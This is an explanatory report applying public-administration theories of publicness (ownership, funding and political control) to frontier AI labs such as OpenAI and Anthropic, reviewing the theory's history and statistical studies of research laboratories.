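# How Public Is a Private AI Lab? Publicness Theory, the Contract State and Frontier AI Developers

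## What it means to call an organization public

Publicness is the degree to which political authority constrains or empowers an organization, whoever owns it. The term comes from public administration, the academic study of governments and the bodies that carry out their work. Scholars there use it for organizations that don't fit neatly into the categories of public and private. A company owned by private shareholders may get almost all its money from government, charge prices set by a state commission, or have to withdraw a product when a federal agency orders it to. Calling such a company private correctly describes its ownership, but not who funds it or who can give it orders.

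Frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, are a recent case of this old puzzle. How public are they as of December 2026, and how public could one become through contracts, computing power and security clearances while its shares stay in private hands? The labs are privately owned and mostly privately funded, and government influences them mainly through political control. That control could grow a great deal without any transfer of shares, but it tends to extend over one product or use at a time, and being able to forbid a lab to do something does not mean that a government runs it. Publicness theorists developed their scheme by studying older kinds of organization, so placing OpenAI or Anthropic on it is an application of their theory, not one of their findings.

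### Ownership, funding and political control

Most writers on publicness use three dimensions, of which ownership is the simplest. A city owns its fire department's engines and stations, and has the right to close a station. No one can buy shares in the department or receive dividends from it.

Funding refers to where an organization's money comes from. A large weapons maker has private shareholders, but governments buy most of what it produces. Merritt, Farnworth and Kienapple (2017) explain in *Developing Organizational Leaders to Manage Publicness* that the source matters because government grants and contracts often come with rules. Fees from consumers are more typical of private organizations.

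Political control means that government, rather than the market, directs an organization through orders, rules, conditions or vetoes. A private electric utility, for example, is about as private as a grocery store in ownership and funding, since investors own it and households pay for it. But unlike a grocery store, the utility needs a state commission's approval to raise its prices.

The fire department is public on all three counts, so nobody disputes its status. The utility and the weapons maker are privately owned but public in other respects, and they differ from each other as much as either differs from the fire department. A common set of dimensions makes it possible to compare all three. Merritt and colleagues describe a course assignment in which students used the same concepts to examine a metropolitan police department, Goodwill Industries and the Indianapolis Power & Light Company.

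The publicness of an organization, or of a whole country, changes over time. Andrews, Boyne and Walker, in *Dimensions of publicness and organizational performance*, note that publicness in developed countries rose after the postwar settlement, then fell under New Right governments and with the spread of New Public Management, the movement to run public bodies more like businesses.

Three dimensions may be too few. *Disentangling Blurring Boundaries* (Dijkstra and Van der Meer, 2003) counts five, adding an organization's legal status and legal powers to ownership, funding and political control. Private-law powers, such as buying, selling, hiring and making contracts, are exercised between equals, while public-law powers can bind people without their consent. A frontier lab has only private-law powers, and even tight government control subjects it to public-law powers without giving it any.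 Dijkstra and Van der Meer also object to the literature's habit of treating every increase in government intervention as proof that the line between public and private has dissolved. They see several lines, and an organization can be on the public side of one and the private side of another, which complicates the question of who answers to whom.

### The core and dimensional approaches

Under the core approach, an organization is public if and only if government owns it. Under the dimensional approach, which the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman set out in the 1980s, an organization can be more or less public along several dimensions, usually the three above.

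The core approach is quick to apply, two people applying it will nearly always agree, and a researcher can use it to split a sample cleanly. Ownership also matters because an owner can sell the organization, close it or replace the people in charge. The approach works less well for organizations in the middle. It puts a weapons maker and a bakery in the same class, and if the weapons maker behaves rather like a government arsenal, ownership does not help explain why. Merritt and colleagues quote Heinrich and Fournier's earlier warning that a simple two-way split of such organizations is likely to produce ambiguous findings.

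The dimensional approach can describe organizations that are neither fully public nor fully private, but someone has to decide how to measure political control and whether a lot of it makes up for a small share of government funding. Careful people can disagree about both. In 1994, Bozeman and Bretschneider tested the two approaches against each other on a sample of research and development laboratories and came to see them as complementary. That view seems sensible for AI labs too. The core approach classifies a company with private owners as private, so everything of interest about its relation to the state lies in the dimensions other than ownership.

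Merritt and colleagues report that some scholars think both approaches measure "governmentalness" rather than publicness, since a government agency can serve its public badly while a charity with no government tie serves it well. Moulton (2009), in *Putting Together the Publicness Puzzle*, therefore asked what makes an organization more likely to produce public outcomes instead of what makes it public. Bozeman and Moulton (2011), in *Integrative Publicness*, distinguished empirical publicness, an organization's mix of political and economic authority, from normative publicness, the degree to which it serves public values, before trying to join the two. Below, "publicness" without an adjective means the empirical kind. The two are easy to confuse when discussing AI labs, because the labs' founding documents state so many public purposes.

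### What a frontier AI lab is

As of December 2026, the main frontier labs in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceX, whose AI arm operates as SpaceXAI, also train large models. Chinese companies do too, but this report covers American contracts, clearances and orders. OpenAI and Anthropic are the more instructive cases because AI is their whole business, so their accounts cover only AI, unlike those of Google or SpaceX.

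Frontier AI developers earn money by selling the use of their models. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $40 billion in August 2026, about double the figure at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), in *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元*, attributes the growth to coding software, subscriptions and a young advertising business. Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, businesses were bringing in more revenue than consumers by November. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second, when it made its first operating profit, and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*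 (2026).

Spending has far exceeded sales for much of this history. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against $13 billion of revenue, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors covered the gap. OpenAI's funding rounds grew from about $6.6 billion in 2024 to $122 billion in March 2026, the last at a valuation of roughly $852 billion (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026). Microsoft held a 27% stake after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in an initial public offering and began trading on November 19, 2026. The offering was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its own offering in June. Google and Meta can pay for their models with advertising revenue.

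Private money on this scale makes the labs less dependent on government than the weapons maker, which would lose most of its business without its government customer. A lab with customers and investors like these can lose a government contract and still pay its staff, so a government that wants to influence it needs leverage other than contracts.

### Public companies and public benefit corporations

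A company "goes public" when it sells shares on an exchange. This differs from the sense of "public" in publicness theory. Anthropic went public in November, but the buyers were private investors, so it is no more public in the theory's sense than before.

The other is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to someone other than its stockholders. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company have adopted this legal form. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to OpenAI's *Built to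 benefit everyone*, OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit foundation that controls it share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022) describes this balancing as a replacement for the ordinary Delaware corporation's ultimate focus on stockholder value. The form therefore gives a board legal cover to turn down profitable business for the sake of the mission, but it does much less to compel a board to do so. Another law firm, Morris Nichols (2020), notes that the named benefit takes no priority over the wider duty to stakeholders. Directors owe the intended beneficiaries no duty that those beneficiaries could enforce. The standard for a balancing decision is also low, since the decision passes if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound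 judgment would approve".

Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in an unlisted company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. For OpenAI, at its March 2026 valuation, that comes to about $17 billion. In a listed company the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is smaller, so a moderately rich individual could meet it at Anthropic. The company must report to stockholders on its progress at least every two years, but it need not show the report to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

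Government has no role in running a public benefit corporation beyond writing the statute and supplying the courts, as it does for every corporation. A public benefit corporation is therefore not a government body, and the form adds nothing to a lab's publicness on any of the three dimensions. It may add to normative publicness if directors use the freedom it gives them.

### Contracts, compute and clearances

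If ownership stays private, political authority has to come in by some other route. Three of them matter most for AI labs.

Government contracts are the oldest of these ties between government and companies. Writers on the "contract state", a government that carries out much of its work through contracts with private bodies, have studied them since the Cold War. A contract gives a company government funding and subjects it to terms, which are a form of political control, so it makes the company more public on two dimensions. A company can normally decline terms it dislikes, which distinguishes a contract from an order. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began over how the military could use the company's models, tests how far that freedom goes.

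Compute is the specialized chips and data centers needed to train and run a model. The labs buy it from private firms under commitments that last for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has to pay its suppliers whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. A government can act as a supplier in this market, by lending public supercomputers or federal land, or as a gatekeeper, by granting or refusing permits and export licenses. If demand fell while these payments were still due, a government willing to share the cost could ask for a lot in return.

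Clearances are less visible. A facility clearance is a US government finding that a company may access classified information. To hold one, a company must remove or mitigate foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). This gives officials a say over who may invest in the company and who may sit on its board, though the government owns no stake in it. Of the three routes, clearances reach furthest into decisions that owners normally make.

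Government can also control a company by legal order, which requires no contract or clearance. After it issued an order to Anthropic in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on such companies should have expected intervention. He also thought OpenAI might hesitate over its next model for fear of the same treatment. If it did, that would be political control over a company that had received no order.

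### What the evidence can show

The evidence comes from theory, statistical studies and case studies. Theory supplies the categories and some reasons to expect them to matter, but it can't establish where a given lab falls. Statistical studies can show whether ownership, funding or control is associated with differences in behavior across many organizations. However, they cover organizations such as government agencies and research laboratories, so their results may not apply to a company worth a trillion dollars. Case studies of earlier contractors are more closely relevant because they follow one relationship over years and can show how control came about, but researchers often chose these cases because something went wrong, so they may not be typical.

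Company filings are good evidence of who owns a lab's shares and how voting power is divided, because a company that misleads investors can be sued. They are still the company's own account, and the cover of Anthropic's registration statement warns that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. Contract records show what the government has agreed to pay, but they give little detail when the work is secret. Government orders and court rulings are the best evidence of political control, because they record what officials tried to do and whether a judge allowed it. They miss cases in which a company quietly gave in before any order or ruling.

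Scenarios are the weakest kind of evidence, but the only kind that covers the future. Several describe "soft nationalization", in which government control over private labs grows without a transfer of ownership. A good scenario can show that each step toward it is possible under existing law, or which step would need a new law, but not that anyone will take those steps.

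## How theorists separated ownership, funding and political control

Theorists added the three dimensions one at a time between 1953 and 1988, usually because an existing scheme grouped organizations that clearly differed. Hal Rainey's textbook *Understanding and Managing Public Organizations* (2009) is a convenient guide to the sequence, though Rainey helped add the third dimension himself.

### Control by politics and control by markets

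In 1953 the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom argued that a country has two basic ways to control its economy, political hierarchy and the price system. Dahl and Lindblom called the hierarchy in a democracy a "polyarchy", because many groups and institutions contend for influence over it. Every country uses some mixture of polyarchy and markets.

Governments can direct people at little expense when people accept their authority. Requiring drivers to stop at a red light, for example, costs far less than paying each of them to stop. But central directives often fit local conditions badly and are hard to change. Markets run on voluntary exchange, which gives producers a reason to make what customers want at low cost. They work badly for national defense, which protects people whether or not they pay for it, and for pollution, which harms people who took no part in the sale.

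Dahl and Lindblom then applied the contrast to organizations. They called an organization that answers mainly to markets an enterprise, and one that belongs to government an agency. An enterprise's revenue depends on what it sells, so waste hurts it directly. The legislature assigns an agency's tasks and money separately, and will probably cut the agency's budget if the agency finds a cheaper way to work. An agency's aims are also harder to measure, so officials tend to supervise it by enforcing procedures instead of judging results.

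They drew a continuum between the pure agency and the pure enterprise. In Rainey's updated version, the organizations in between include the Tennessee Valley Authority (a government-owned power producer), the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the weapons maker General Dynamics and private electric utilities.

Placing organizations on a single line between agency and enterprise requires ranking them. General Dynamics depends on government contracts, while a utility needs a commission's approval for its prices. To decide which belongs nearer the government end, a theorist has to judge whether funding or regulation counts for more, and the finished line doesn't show that judgment. Dahl and Lindblom also never explained how their claims about agencies and enterprises apply to the organizations in between, so readers can only assume that the features of an agency fade gradually along the line.

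### Ownership crossed with funding

In 1973, Gary Wamsley and Mayer Zald separated public ownership from public funding, which gave four types of organization. Government both owns and funds the Social Security Administration and police departments. It owns the US Postal Service, but customers pay for the mail. The typical defense contractor is privately owned but gets most of its money from government. Grocery chains, IBM and the YMCA, a charity, are privately owned and funded.

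Rainey lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory among the privately owned, publicly funded organizations. It fits awkwardly there because the government owns the laboratory and hires a contractor to run it, so even ownership, the simplest of the dimensions, can be classified in two ways.

IBM, General Motors and General Electric all had large government contracts, but Rainey still counts them as privately funded because they earned most of their revenue from private sales and were fairly free to stop dealing with government. That freedom is a matter of bargaining power, which does not always depend on the share of revenue that comes from government. A company that makes a fifth of its sales to government might find them impossible to replace, while another that makes half might have private customers ready to buy instead.

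The four types leave out regulation altogether, so a private electric utility lands in the same cell as a grocery chain.

### Perry and Rainey's eight types

James Perry and Rainey filled that gap in 1988 by adding a third question, whether polyarchy or the market directs the organization, which they called the mode of social control. "Political" in the table below stands for polyarchy. Three questions with two answers each give eight types. The version here comes from Rainey's textbook, which cites studies from 1992 and 2000 alongside the types, so some examples may be newer than the 1988 article.

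| Type | Ownership | Funding | Mode of social control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau | Public | Public | Political | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Government corporation | Public | Private | Political | Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation |
| Government-sponsored enterprise | Private | Public | Political | Corporation for Public Broadcasting |
| Regulated enterprise | Private | Private | Political | Private electric utilities |
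| Government enterprise | Public | Public | Market | Government printing office that must sell its services to agencies |
| State-owned enterprise | Public | Private | Market | Airbus |
| Government contractor | Private | Public | Market | Grumman |
| Private enterprise | Private | Private | Market | IBM |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the printing office differ in only one column of the table. The government owns both, and public money funds both. But the printing office gets its money only if agencies buy its services, so it has to please customers in a way that the bureau does not.

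Some of the placements are debatable. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the textbook uses Fannie Mae as its example of a government-sponsored enterprise, but Fannie Mae made its money by pooling mortgages and selling them to investors, which makes it a regulated enterprise by the table's criteria. Grumman, a maker of military aircraft, counts as market-controlled, presumably because a contractor competes for work and can decline it. But Rainey also notes that some defense contractors get so much funding and direction from government that analysts have equated them with government bureaus, and on that view Grumman belongs several rows higher.

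### A frontier lab in the table

Perry and Rainey wrote long before frontier AI labs existed, so placing one in their table applies their scheme to a case they did not consider. A lab is a private enterprise, in the same cell as IBM, if it has private shareholders, earns its revenue from subscribers and businesses, and decides what to build based on what customers will buy.

If military and intelligence agencies became the lab's main customers but nothing else changed, it would be a government contractor, like Grumman. It would still negotiate its terms and turn down work it disliked. If all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from private customers, and those customers kept spending as much, government would have to spend more than $16.8 billion a quarter to supply most of the company's revenue.

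Now suppose that only political control changes. The lab keeps its customers and investors, but a federal body must approve each new model before release and can order old ones off the market. The lab becomes a regulated enterprise, like the electric utilities. Government needs legal power and some competent staff for this, but very little money compared with funding the lab. If the lab's funding also became public, it would be a government-sponsored enterprise. Four of the eight cells are for privately owned organizations, and a lab could move through all four without any change in ownership.

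It is much harder to tell when a lab has crossed the boundary for control than the one for funding, because only revenue has a natural halfway point. An order that stops the sale of one product leaves the rest of a company's decisions to the market, whereas a utility needs its commission's approval every time it wants to raise prices. Perry and Rainey's table has no rule for classifying cases between these two.

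### Bozeman's two kinds of authority

Barry Bozeman replaced the yes-or-no questions with scales. He and Jeffrey Straussman proposed the concept of publicness in a 1983 book chapter, and Bozeman developed it into a theory in *All Organizations Are Public* (1987). In *The End of Publicness?* (2013), the health services researcher Stuart Anderson quotes its central claim that "some organizations are governmental, but all organizations are public."

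One of the theory's two axes is economic authority, the control that an organization's owners and managers have over its revenue and assets. It includes the power to raise capital, decide how much to borrow, keep a surplus and sell ownership rights. An owner who runs a private firm has far more economic authority than the head of a tax-funded bureau.

Bozeman traced political authority from citizens, who hold primary authority, to public officials, who hold secondary authority, and then to the organization itself, whose tertiary authority affects what it produces. Political authority can enable an organization as well as constrain it. A bank's charter, for example, lets it take deposits and also subjects it to inspection.

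Each kind of authority affects organizations through their ordinary processes, and the most studied of these is acquiring resources. In 1989 Bozeman and Michael Crow examined the history of American aerospace companies, all privately owned. They found that the companies' financial support came from profits on government contracts, subsidies, trust funds and user charges, which carried different degrees of government constraint. Nutt and Backoff (1993), in *Organizational Publicness and Its Implications for Strategic Management*, describe the same process from a manager's perspective. A fire department that can't charge for its services has to treat the bodies that set its budget as its market, while a state natural resources department depends on such bodies somewhat less because it sells licenses.

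Goal-setting is a second process. A statute may set an agency's mission, while a company usually chooses its own products. When Bozeman and Bretschneider tested the theory on research laboratories in 1994, they measured government's part in setting goals and agendas separately from the laboratories' communications with officials. Roughly, economic authority works through the resource process and political authority through goals and communications, though conditional public funding involves both.

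Bozeman's grid measures political and economic authority on separate axes, so an organization can move toward government without moving away from the market, which is impossible on a single public-private line. Anderson explains that an organization can have a high degree of both kinds of authority, and that one of its activities can be under political authority while another is under economic authority. An AI lab that had to submit every model for federal approval but raised capital, set salaries and spent its profits as it liked would be high on both axes. A small club of volunteers, with almost no property and no attention from officials, would be low on both. A single line would put the lab and the club near the middle and hide this difference.

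Rainey and Anderson describe the political axis differently, and the difference matters for companies. Rainey describes political authority as something an organization holds, a power to act for the community and make decisions that bind it. Anderson describes highly public organizations as those subject to a high level of government control. A police department scores high on both readings, but a tightly regulated AI lab scores high only on Anderson's. Officials can stop the lab from releasing a model, but the lab can't compel anyone to do anything. Anderson's reading is more useful for companies, and it is close to what Merritt and colleagues give as the traditional definition.

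Their account also shows how the theory changed as researchers used it. They treat government ownership, funding and regulation as three indicators of political authority, while the 1987 grid treats government control of an organization's finances as a loss of economic authority. The familiar three dimensions are therefore closer to Perry and Rainey's questions, answered on a scale, than to Bozeman's original axes. Rainey kept both the eight-type table and the grid in the fifth edition of the textbook (2014).

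### Serving the public and answering to government

Everything so far concerns empirical publicness, but normative publicness needs a separate theory. Rainey's example is a military base, which may serve the public interest and act for the nation while keeping the public out.

In a later book (2007), Bozeman defined a society's public values as those on which there is normative consensus about what citizens are entitled to, what they owe to one another and to the state, and which principles should guide government. Mark Moore's better-known *Creating Public Value* (1995) concentrates on what government managers produce with authorization from citizens and their representatives, whereas Bozeman allows that private bodies can also advance public values and that governments can fail them. His examples of public values failure include an international market in which poor people sell their organs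 to survive and a legislature that passes no gun control when public opinion strongly favors it.

Anyone who claims that an organization serves public values has to specify which ones. Torben Beck Jørgensen and Bozeman searched the scholarly literature for public values and found seven groups, some in conflict with others. For an AI lab, openness can conflict with national security. Greater government control can also make an organization less public in the normative sense. A government order to remove safeguards from a lab's models would make the lab more public in the empirical sense, but might well make it serve public values worse.

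Stephanie Moulton tried to identify what makes good outcomes more likely. *Putting Together the Publicness Puzzle* defines "realized publicness" as public outcomes that institutions embodying public values help to predict. These institutions can be regulative, associative or cultural-cognitive. Regulative institutions are rules backed by inspection and sanctions. Associative institutions are obligations an organization takes on through its ties to others. Cultural-cognitive institutions are shared assumptions about what the organization is for and how such organizations behave. Only regulative institutions look much like government control. Moulton applied the framework to mortgage lenders, which are private companies. The Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer neighborhoods, is one of several influences on them.

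Feeney and Welch (2012) tested the idea more fully in *Realized Publicness at Public and Private Research Universities*, using a survey of scientists and engineers at American research universities. They found that the factors linked to public outcomes differed between research, teaching and service. Federal support and affiliation with a federal laboratory, which they class as associative, were linked to more research output. Tuition and fee levels, a regulative measure, helped explain teaching, and academics' perceived influence at work helped explain both teaching and service.

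Bozeman and Moulton tried to join the empirical and normative traditions in *Integrative Publicness*, while conceding that scholars had good reason to keep them apart, since mixing description with prescription causes practical and philosophical trouble. They treat normative publicness as the end and empirical publicness as part of the means. A manager starts with a public value and considers what resources are available to achieve it. The empirical part adds a resource that managers tend to overlook, the surrounding institutions and the way the organization is set up. Bozeman and Moulton offered this approach as a heuristic for managers and illustrated it with policies that use technology to promote economic development. It doesn't yield a score, and it can't settle whether more government control of a particular organization would be good.

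Merritt's *What Makes an Organization Public?* widens the concept further, drawing on interviews with senior managers of mental health and substance abuse treatment facilities. The managers tied publicness to political authority, but also to "horizontal engagement" and engagement with the public. That may well be how they experience it, but under this wider meaning an AI lab could raise its publicness score by holding public consultations that no official attended. The score would then no longer measure how much power government had over the lab. It seems better to measure political authority and engagement separately, then examine whether they occur together.

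### Whether the dimensions are independent

Bozeman held that the dimensions of publicness are independent of an organization's legal status and of one another. This is right in the sense that knowing who owns an organization isn't enough to know who funds or directs it, since each of Perry and Rainey's eight cells contains a real organization.

The case for separation is weaker for Bozeman's own axes, economic and political authority. Rainey writes that economic authority decreases as government gains control over an organization's finances. But control over finances is a form of political control, so a single rule, such as a cap on what a company may borrow, moves the company on both axes. Only rules that don't concern finances, such as a ban on a product feature, move it on one, and even those will usually reduce its sales.

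Changes in one dimension also tend to cause changes in another. The 2008 financial crisis is the clearest recent example. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac faced collapse, and government officials took them over and restructured them. Walker and Bozeman observed in mid-2010 that banks, the "bastions of privateness", had come to rely on tax dollars and were under much greater political control. The banks needed the money, so they were in no position to refuse the rules that came with it.

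Researchers can and should examine each dimension on its own, but the dimensions are not independent. A lab that took on a large amount of public money would probably change in other ways too. The example above changes only the funding to show how the table works, and it isn't a forecast.

### Whether they add up

Combining the dimensions into one number loses the distinctions that Wamsley, Zald, Perry and Rainey drew. If an organization gets a point for each public answer in Perry and Rainey's table, a bureau scores three and a private enterprise scores zero. The state-owned enterprise (Airbus), the government contractor (Grumman) and the regulated enterprise (the electric utility) all score one, and three other types score two. This reduces the eight types to four scores.

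Weighting ownership, funding and political control would break the ties, but somebody would have to choose the weights. There is no common unit for comparing a percentage of revenue from government with a veto over product releases, so the choice of weights would determine whether a lab ranked above or below a utility.

There is a deeper problem, which appears in the models that Andrews, Boyne and Walker used to organize research on performance. Write *O*, *F* and *C* for the degree of public ownership, public funding and political control. If each has a separate effect on some outcome *Y*, such as efficiency, then

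*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*O* + *b*₂*F* + *b*₃*C*

and adding the dimensions makes sense, provided that one knows the *b*s. But heavy regulation of a company's strategy and products may wipe out whatever difference private ownership and funding would otherwise make, as Anderson notes in summarizing their work. In that case the equation needs further terms:

*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*O* + *b*₂*F* + *b*₃*C* + *b*₄(*O* × *C*) + *b*₅(*F* × *C*)

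The effect of ownership is now *b*₁ + *b*₄*C*, so it depends on the degree of political control, and no fixed number of points for ownership can be right for every organization. In a further model, the effects of all three dimensions also depend on the organization's internal structure and management. The weights may also differ between outcomes, so an index that predicted efficiency could be useless for predicting fairness.

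It makes sense to report an AI lab's ownership, funding and political control side by side. "Privately owned, 5% government revenue, federal approval needed for new models" is longer than "publicness: 0.4", but readers can tell from it in which respects the lab is public.

### Whether a concept that covers everything distinguishes anything

If all organizations are public, as Bozeman put it, calling one public conveys nothing. Nutt and Backoff, both sympathetic readers, called the slogan "perhaps a bit extreme" but kept the idea because it directs attention to constraints and powers that managers overlook.

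Even if every organization is public to some degree, the concept of publicness can still be useful for comparing how public they are. This is logically sound, but it depends heavily on measurement. According to Anderson, researchers generally agree that more government control means more publicness, but finding measures of the amount has proved challenging. The concept can therefore separate a fire department from a bakery, which are easy to tell apart without it, but it is less reliable for the mixed cases for which Bozeman designed it.

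Anderson's own objection goes further, concluding, mainly for health care, that public and private bodies are alike in all important respects, meaning results such as efficiency and quality. This reverses a 1953 remark by Wallace Sayre, who taught at Columbia University, that the two are alike only in unimportant respects. Anderson would have researchers study management instead of publicness. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of organization theory, had earlier held that public and private bodies have more similarities than differences, and late in life he called it simply false that public ones cannot be as efficient.

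Moulton accepts that the usual measures of publicness have at most a modest effect on public outcomes. Moulton considers two explanations, that publicness describes organizations without predicting much about what they achieve or that the measures capture too little of the theory, and favors the second. This reply is legitimate but slightly risky, since a theorist can meet any disappointing result by asking for better measures. It is useful only if the better measures predict outcomes. Feeney and Welch's results are encouraging, though a study with several measures and several outcomes has many chances to find a connection.

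Another reply is that critics have looked for differences in the wrong places. Rainey and Bozeman (2000) reviewed surveys of managers and did not find some differences that nearly every scholar expected. Government managers did not describe their goals as vaguer, or their organizations as more bound by formal rules in general, than business managers did. But the two groups gave sharply different answers about the rules for personnel and purchasing. This is roughly what Bozeman's theory predicts, since it holds that political authority acts through particular processes rather than a general atmosphere of bureaucracy. For an AI lab, it suggests asking which decisions government has a say in before asking how public the company is overall.

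Rainey also asks those who deny any distinction between public and private organizations whether we could then nationalize all industrial firms, or put their chief executives on the federal pay scale. Few people who say that management is the same everywhere would agree to either.

Some legal questions require a yes-or-no answer, which degrees of publicness don't provide. The US Constitution restrains government, and it applies to private bodies only when a court finds that their conduct amounts to "state action". *The Public–Private Distinction* coded the text of landmark state action cases to find which factors are necessary or sufficient for such a finding, and used them to derive a minimum and a maximum definition of "public". If a lab cut off a customer at an agency's urging and the customer sued, the judge would need a threshold for state action, which Bozeman's grid doesn't contain.

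## What statistical studies of publicness found

Research laboratories are the organizations most like AI labs that publicness researchers have studied statistically. Governments, universities and companies all run laboratories that do similar work, so differences in red tape between them are easier to attribute to ownership than differences between, say, a tax office and a bakery. *Red Tape and Task Delays in Public and Private Organizations* compares more than 900 research-intensive organizations. It measures red tape by how long core tasks take, which is more concrete than asking managers how bureaucratic their workplace feels.

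### Crow and Bozeman's classification of laboratories

Analysts of science policy traditionally classified laboratories as government, private or university. Crow and Bozeman (1987), in *A new typology for R&D laboratories*, called this outmoded because political and market influences on laboratories had become intermingled. They proposed classifying laboratories by those influences instead of by who ran them.

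The scheme, which Crow and Bozeman set out at length in their book *Limited by Design* (1998), was part of a research program that lasted about 15 years. They counted any science or engineering facility with at least 25 staff as a laboratory. Rick Borchelt's review of the book, *Making Sense of the National Labs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), reports that the United States had between 16,000 and 17,000 laboratories by that definition. About 700 were federal and at least 14,000 were industrial.

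Crow and Bozeman placed each laboratory on two scales. The first, publicness, measured how far government influences the research agenda, through funding decisions or in other ways. The second measured market influence, which they judged from the economic character of what the laboratory produces. Dividing each scale into low, moderate and high gives nine types of laboratory, and they thought each type needed its own policy.

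Most laboratories fell into the types that their ownership alone would suggest. More than 90% of the government laboratories fell into two of the nine types, both with high government influence. About 70% of the university laboratories also fell into two types, "hybrid science" and "public science", which combine low market influence with moderate or high government influence. Borchelt, who had trained as a biologist, expected a classification to reveal relationships that would otherwise go unnoticed, and he was disappointed. If nearly all government laboratories are alike in these respects, a single policy for them looks more reasonable than Crow and Bozeman allowed.

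That criticism is fair for government laboratories but weaker for the rest. Nearly a third of the university laboratories fell outside the two expected types, and the label "university" doesn't identify which ones.

A more serious problem is that some findings may be circular. According to Borchelt, the book's concept of publicness also includes whether a laboratory's output is proprietary, in the public domain or a mix of the two. If a laboratory counts as more public partly because it publishes its results, a finding that public laboratories publish more would be true by definition. Findings about red tape or cooperation with other laboratories don't have this problem, because neither is part of the classification.

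Crow and Bozeman did not classify AI companies, but their criteria are easy to apply to one. A frontier lab that keeps its models proprietary, sells access to them and chooses its own research agenda would rate high on market influence and low on government influence. It would become more public on their scale if officials began to influence what it researched, even if they paid for none of the work. Their unit of analysis was the laboratory, which can be smaller than a company, so a team inside OpenAI or Google that worked only on classified projects could belong to a different type from another team at the same company. An average for the whole company would not describe either team accurately.

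### How laboratories differed

Bozeman and Crow (1990), in *The environments of U.S. R&D laboratories*, tested an earlier version of the classification on survey data from 966 laboratories. They compared it with the traditional division into government, industry and university, and asked how well each accounted for red tape, scientific and technical output, and the amount of cooperative research.

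The traditional division of laboratories by sector was enough to show how bureaucratic a laboratory was. It explained output and cooperative research less fully, and the mix of political and market influence added information about both.

Emmert and Crow (1988) studied 250 research and development laboratories, many of them with ambiguous ownership. Anderson summarizes their results in *The End of Publicness?*. Types of laboratory differed clearly in how much administration they had and in what they produced. The variables with the most explanatory power were government's influence on a laboratory's goals and how the laboratory got its resources.

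These results suggest that if government began to influence a private AI lab's goals, the first signs might be changes in what the lab worked on and with whom, while its hiring and purchasing stayed much like any other company's. This is only a rough expectation, because the laboratories surveyed had reached their positions by many different routes.

### Bozeman and Bretschneider's test of the two approaches

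In 1994, Bozeman and Bretschneider compared how well the core and dimensional approaches explained the outputs and internal processes of research and development laboratories. They used a laboratory's formal legal status to represent the core approach and numerical scales to represent the dimensional approach. Two of the scales measured government's role in setting the laboratory's goals and agenda, and two others measured the laboratory's dealings with external government bodies.

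Ownership and political influence both helped explain how laboratories behaved. The scales of political influence explained differences that legal status did not, and legal status still had explanatory power once the scales were in the model. The two measures also predicted different aspects of behavior.

The most likely explanation is that government ownership brings rules that political influence alone does not. A federal laboratory has to follow government procedures for hiring and purchasing regardless of what it researches. A company whose research is guided by a government agenda may have to follow some of those procedures, but only where a contract or regulation requires it. The surveys that Rainey and Bozeman reviewed fit this explanation because government and business managers disagreed most sharply about personnel and purchasing rules.

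The comparison also put the dimensional approach at a slight disadvantage. Researchers can record a laboratory's legal status with almost no error, but measures of political influence are inevitably noisier. When a statistical model includes two related causes, it usually underestimates the effect of the one measured less accurately and attributes part of that effect to the other. The scales still had some explanatory power despite this disadvantage, which counts in their favor.

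The result is a reason to consider ownership when studying AI labs. Ownership can't explain differences among privately owned companies, but it may well explain why they all differ from a government laboratory. A private lab under heavy political control would probably still differ from Los Alamos in some ways.

### Andrews, Boyne and Walker's review

Only a small part of the literature on publicness is about laboratories. Andrews and colleagues reviewed research on many kinds of organizations to see whether publicness affected performance, which they defined as effectiveness, efficiency and equity. They found 129 articles that met their initial criteria and kept 31. The other 98 were theoretical, reviewed other people's evidence, compared organizations that did not vary in publicness, used unsuitable measures of performance, did not test for statistical significance, or dealt with privatization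 or contracting.

They sorted the 31 studies by dimension of publicness and type of performance, then assessed how often researchers found a significant relationship. Most of the studies concerned ownership. On balance, these showed no significant relationship between ownership and either efficiency or effectiveness. Publicly owned organizations seemed to treat people more equitably, but only three studies looked at this.

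Very few studies had examined funding, too few to support a firm conclusion, but there were hints that public funding is associated with greater efficiency, which would surprise many economists. Only two studies had examined political control.

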